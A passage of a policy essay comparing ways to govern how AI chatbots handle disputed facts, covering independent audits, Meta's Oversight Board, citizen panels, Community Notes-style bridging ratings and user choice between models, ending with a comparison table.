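An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. To reduce this conflict of interest, several developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. A powerful auditor might also impose its own views on disputed questions. To prevent that, *AI's Political Architecture* recommends that outside organisations check whether a company describes its methods clearly and accurately, but leave the company free to decide how to handle hard questions.

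### An outside board

The Oversight Board's record at Meta is the best evidence on whether an outside body can restrain a technology company. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its policy recommendations are not, according to Dawn's *Facebook board admits frustrations in oversight work*.

The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* counts 317 recommendations since 2021. It groups together the 74% that Meta has carried out, is carrying out or says describe work it already does. Combining these categories makes the board look more influential than counting only completed changes would. In an appendix to its report on the second half of 2025, Meta lists 21 recommendations as complete, 49 as in progress and 17 as long-term.

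The board has still achieved some concrete improvements. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta now tells more users when it has removed their content because a government reported it as illegal. Over one year, the rate of such notices rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

The Oversight Board had less success with the COVID-19 list. Meta asked for its advice in July 2022 (Clegg, 2022, *Meta Asks Oversight Board to Advise on COVID-19 Misinformation Policies*), and the board answered nine months later. Two weeks after that, the World Health Organization ended the global emergency. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation* explains that the company's criteria for removing such claims no longer applied. According to Engadget's *Meta rolls back COVID-19 misinformation rules in many countries*, Meta then stopped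 enforcing the rules wherever the emergency had ended. This made a full review of the 80 claims on the list less urgent, so the episode shows little about whether Meta would have carried one out properly.

Meta also decides when to ask the board for advice. It didn't consult the board before announcing the end of its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, as Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US* reports. Dawn (2025) reports that the board later called the decision hasty. In March 2026 the board asked Meta to report every six months on how it chooses countries for its replacement programme. In *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promises to update the board but doesn't commit to that timetable.

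Meta funds the board, so critics also worry about capture. The trust that holds the money gives some protection, and the board has criticised Meta often enough to show some independence. Its limited powers are the bigger weakness. A board for AI models would be stronger if several developers funded it, if it could review any entry in a register without an invitation, and if its decisions on those entries were binding. It would also have to work much faster than Meta's board did on COVID-19.

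### Citizen panels

None of the mechanisms so far gives the public much of a role in writing the rules. Anthropic tried to give the public one in 2023, when it worked with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project to ask 1,000 Americans for rules, an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. Roughly half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on its own. The model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests, and the two did about equally well in language and mathematics. Anthropic later took a principle about disability rights from the exercise and added it to Claude's constitution.

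The participants also wanted balanced information that reflects all sides. That would be a good rule for the laboratory theory, but a model that followed it literally would give too much weight to the claim that vaccines cause autism. A panel should therefore test its rules on real examples before adopting them.

In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry recruited about 450 people through text messages sent at random to discuss AI and false information online. In 2025 OpenAI had more than 1,000 people in several countries rank model answers and compared their rankings with its Model Spec. The rankings mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI revised some passages where they didn't. These exercises dealt mainly with values and general rules, so they show little about how a panel would handle a disputed fact.

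A random sample of a thousand people can't speak for a billion users, but it is likely to be more representative than the people who volunteer comments. Who sets the agenda may matter more. Cohen and Suzor cite interviews suggesting that commercial laboratories prefer "narrowly scoped, rapid input consultations" to involving the public in defining the problem. A developer could answer that criticism by letting the panel choose its own topics and replying publicly to every recommendation. The panel would meet the test of representation, but other people would still have to assess the evidence on each claim.

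### Ratings from people who usually disagree

Community Notes gives many more people a say, and it does so claim by claim. To find notes that appeal to both sides, X's software predicts each volunteer's rating with a formula, which Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out:

predicted rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater tends to be, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion that the software infers from past ratings. If only people on one side of that scale like a note, the last term accounts for most of their praise and *i*ₙ stays low. To be published, a note needs an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 and an *f*ₙ between −0.5 and 0.5, and must meet other conditions.

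A note also needs enough ratings. Laprevotte shows that *i*ₙ = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97), where *k* is the number of ratings and *r* is their average after allowing for the raters' generosity and opinions. A note with an *r* of 0.8 therefore needs nine ratings, and one with an *r* of 0.5 needs 36. In Laprevotte's reconstruction, 529,847 unpublished notes met the other main conditions, and about a third of those had good enough ratings but too few of them.

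As a result, few notes are published, about 9% on X and 6% at Meta, according to Laprevotte. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that X's share has broadly fallen since May 2024. Coverage is also poor on serious subjects. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that 87.9% of notes on health never received a verdict, and *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation went unpublished.

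The notes that do appear usually come late. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, cite a median delay of 18.1 hours, by which time a typical post has already received most of its reposts. Both writing and rating notes take time. *Beyond the Crowd* reports that the first note on a misleading health post took a median of 10.4 hours to appear. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that successful notes then took a median of 6.2 hours to be rated helpful, though the average was 21.7 hours because some took much longer.

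Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes that X has already published. In a test on 857,256 past notes, this rule would have published another 35,945 notes, which raters judged about as good as the notes that only X's system published. For notes that both systems published, it would have been faster by a median of just 0.9 hours.

A chatbot developer could use such ratings to choose answers, much as Stray's rule of maximum equal approval would. Delay would matter less than on X, because the developer could collect ratings before releasing the answer and people would keep asking the question for months. Arora and colleagues found that existing notes are often reusable. Of 916 matching posts on the social network Bluesky, 438 appeared after X's users had rated a relevant note helpful.

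Poor coverage would be a bigger problem, because the two sides are least likely to accept the same answer on the most divisive claims. If no answer were acceptable to both, the model could describe the dispute.

Agreement doesn't prove that an answer is true, but in one study Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of X's notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. He also cites simulations in which a coordinated minority of 5–20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. A developer could reduce that risk by choosing raters at random instead of letting them pick what to rate. It would also have to make sure the raters disagreed about something relevant. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* gives the example of software that divides people by their support for a football star. Agreement between those groups would mean little on a question about vaccines.

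### Choosing between models

People who still reject a judgment can use a different model, or a developer can offer them choices within one product. In the survey by Neumann and colleagues, 79% of participants wanted some influence over system prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. Ready-made settings were more popular. One setting might make a model report every serious dispute, while another might make it indicate which side it rates as more likely.

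Critics fear that this would leave each party with its own chatbot and its own facts. American newspapers were once divided by party. According to *AI's Political Architecture*, almost 90% of urban dailies that covered politics in 1870 advertised a connection to a party. Social networks have recently begun to divide in a similar way.

Reassuringly, the essay also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted political answers as better than slanted ones. But they didn't know which company's model had written each answer, and they might choose differently if a politician they admired endorsed a chatbot. A developer can limit the danger by letting users choose how its model handles uncertainty while keeping the same evidence and register for everyone. Partisan developers could still do otherwise, but if they published their rules, their users would at least know what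 they had chosen.

### How the mechanisms compare

A large developer could combine these mechanisms. A citizen panel would help write the rules, specialists would maintain the register, an outside board would decide appeals, and auditors would look for judgments missing from the register. People who remained unconvinced could switch to another model. A small developer with few users might need only published rules and a short register.

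In the table, "partly" means that a mechanism helps with a test but isn't enough to pass it. Community Notes, for example, allows a note's status to change only for the first two weeks.

| Mechanism | Published rules | Stated reasons | A way to contest | Representation of those affected | Revision on new evidence | A real alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published specifications and prompts | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
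| Public register | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, if reviews happen on time | No |
| Notice and appeal | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Independent audits | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Outside board | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Citizen panel | Partly | Partly | No | Yes, if well chosen | No | No |
| Ratings from people who usually disagree | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
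| Choice of models | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the models really differ |
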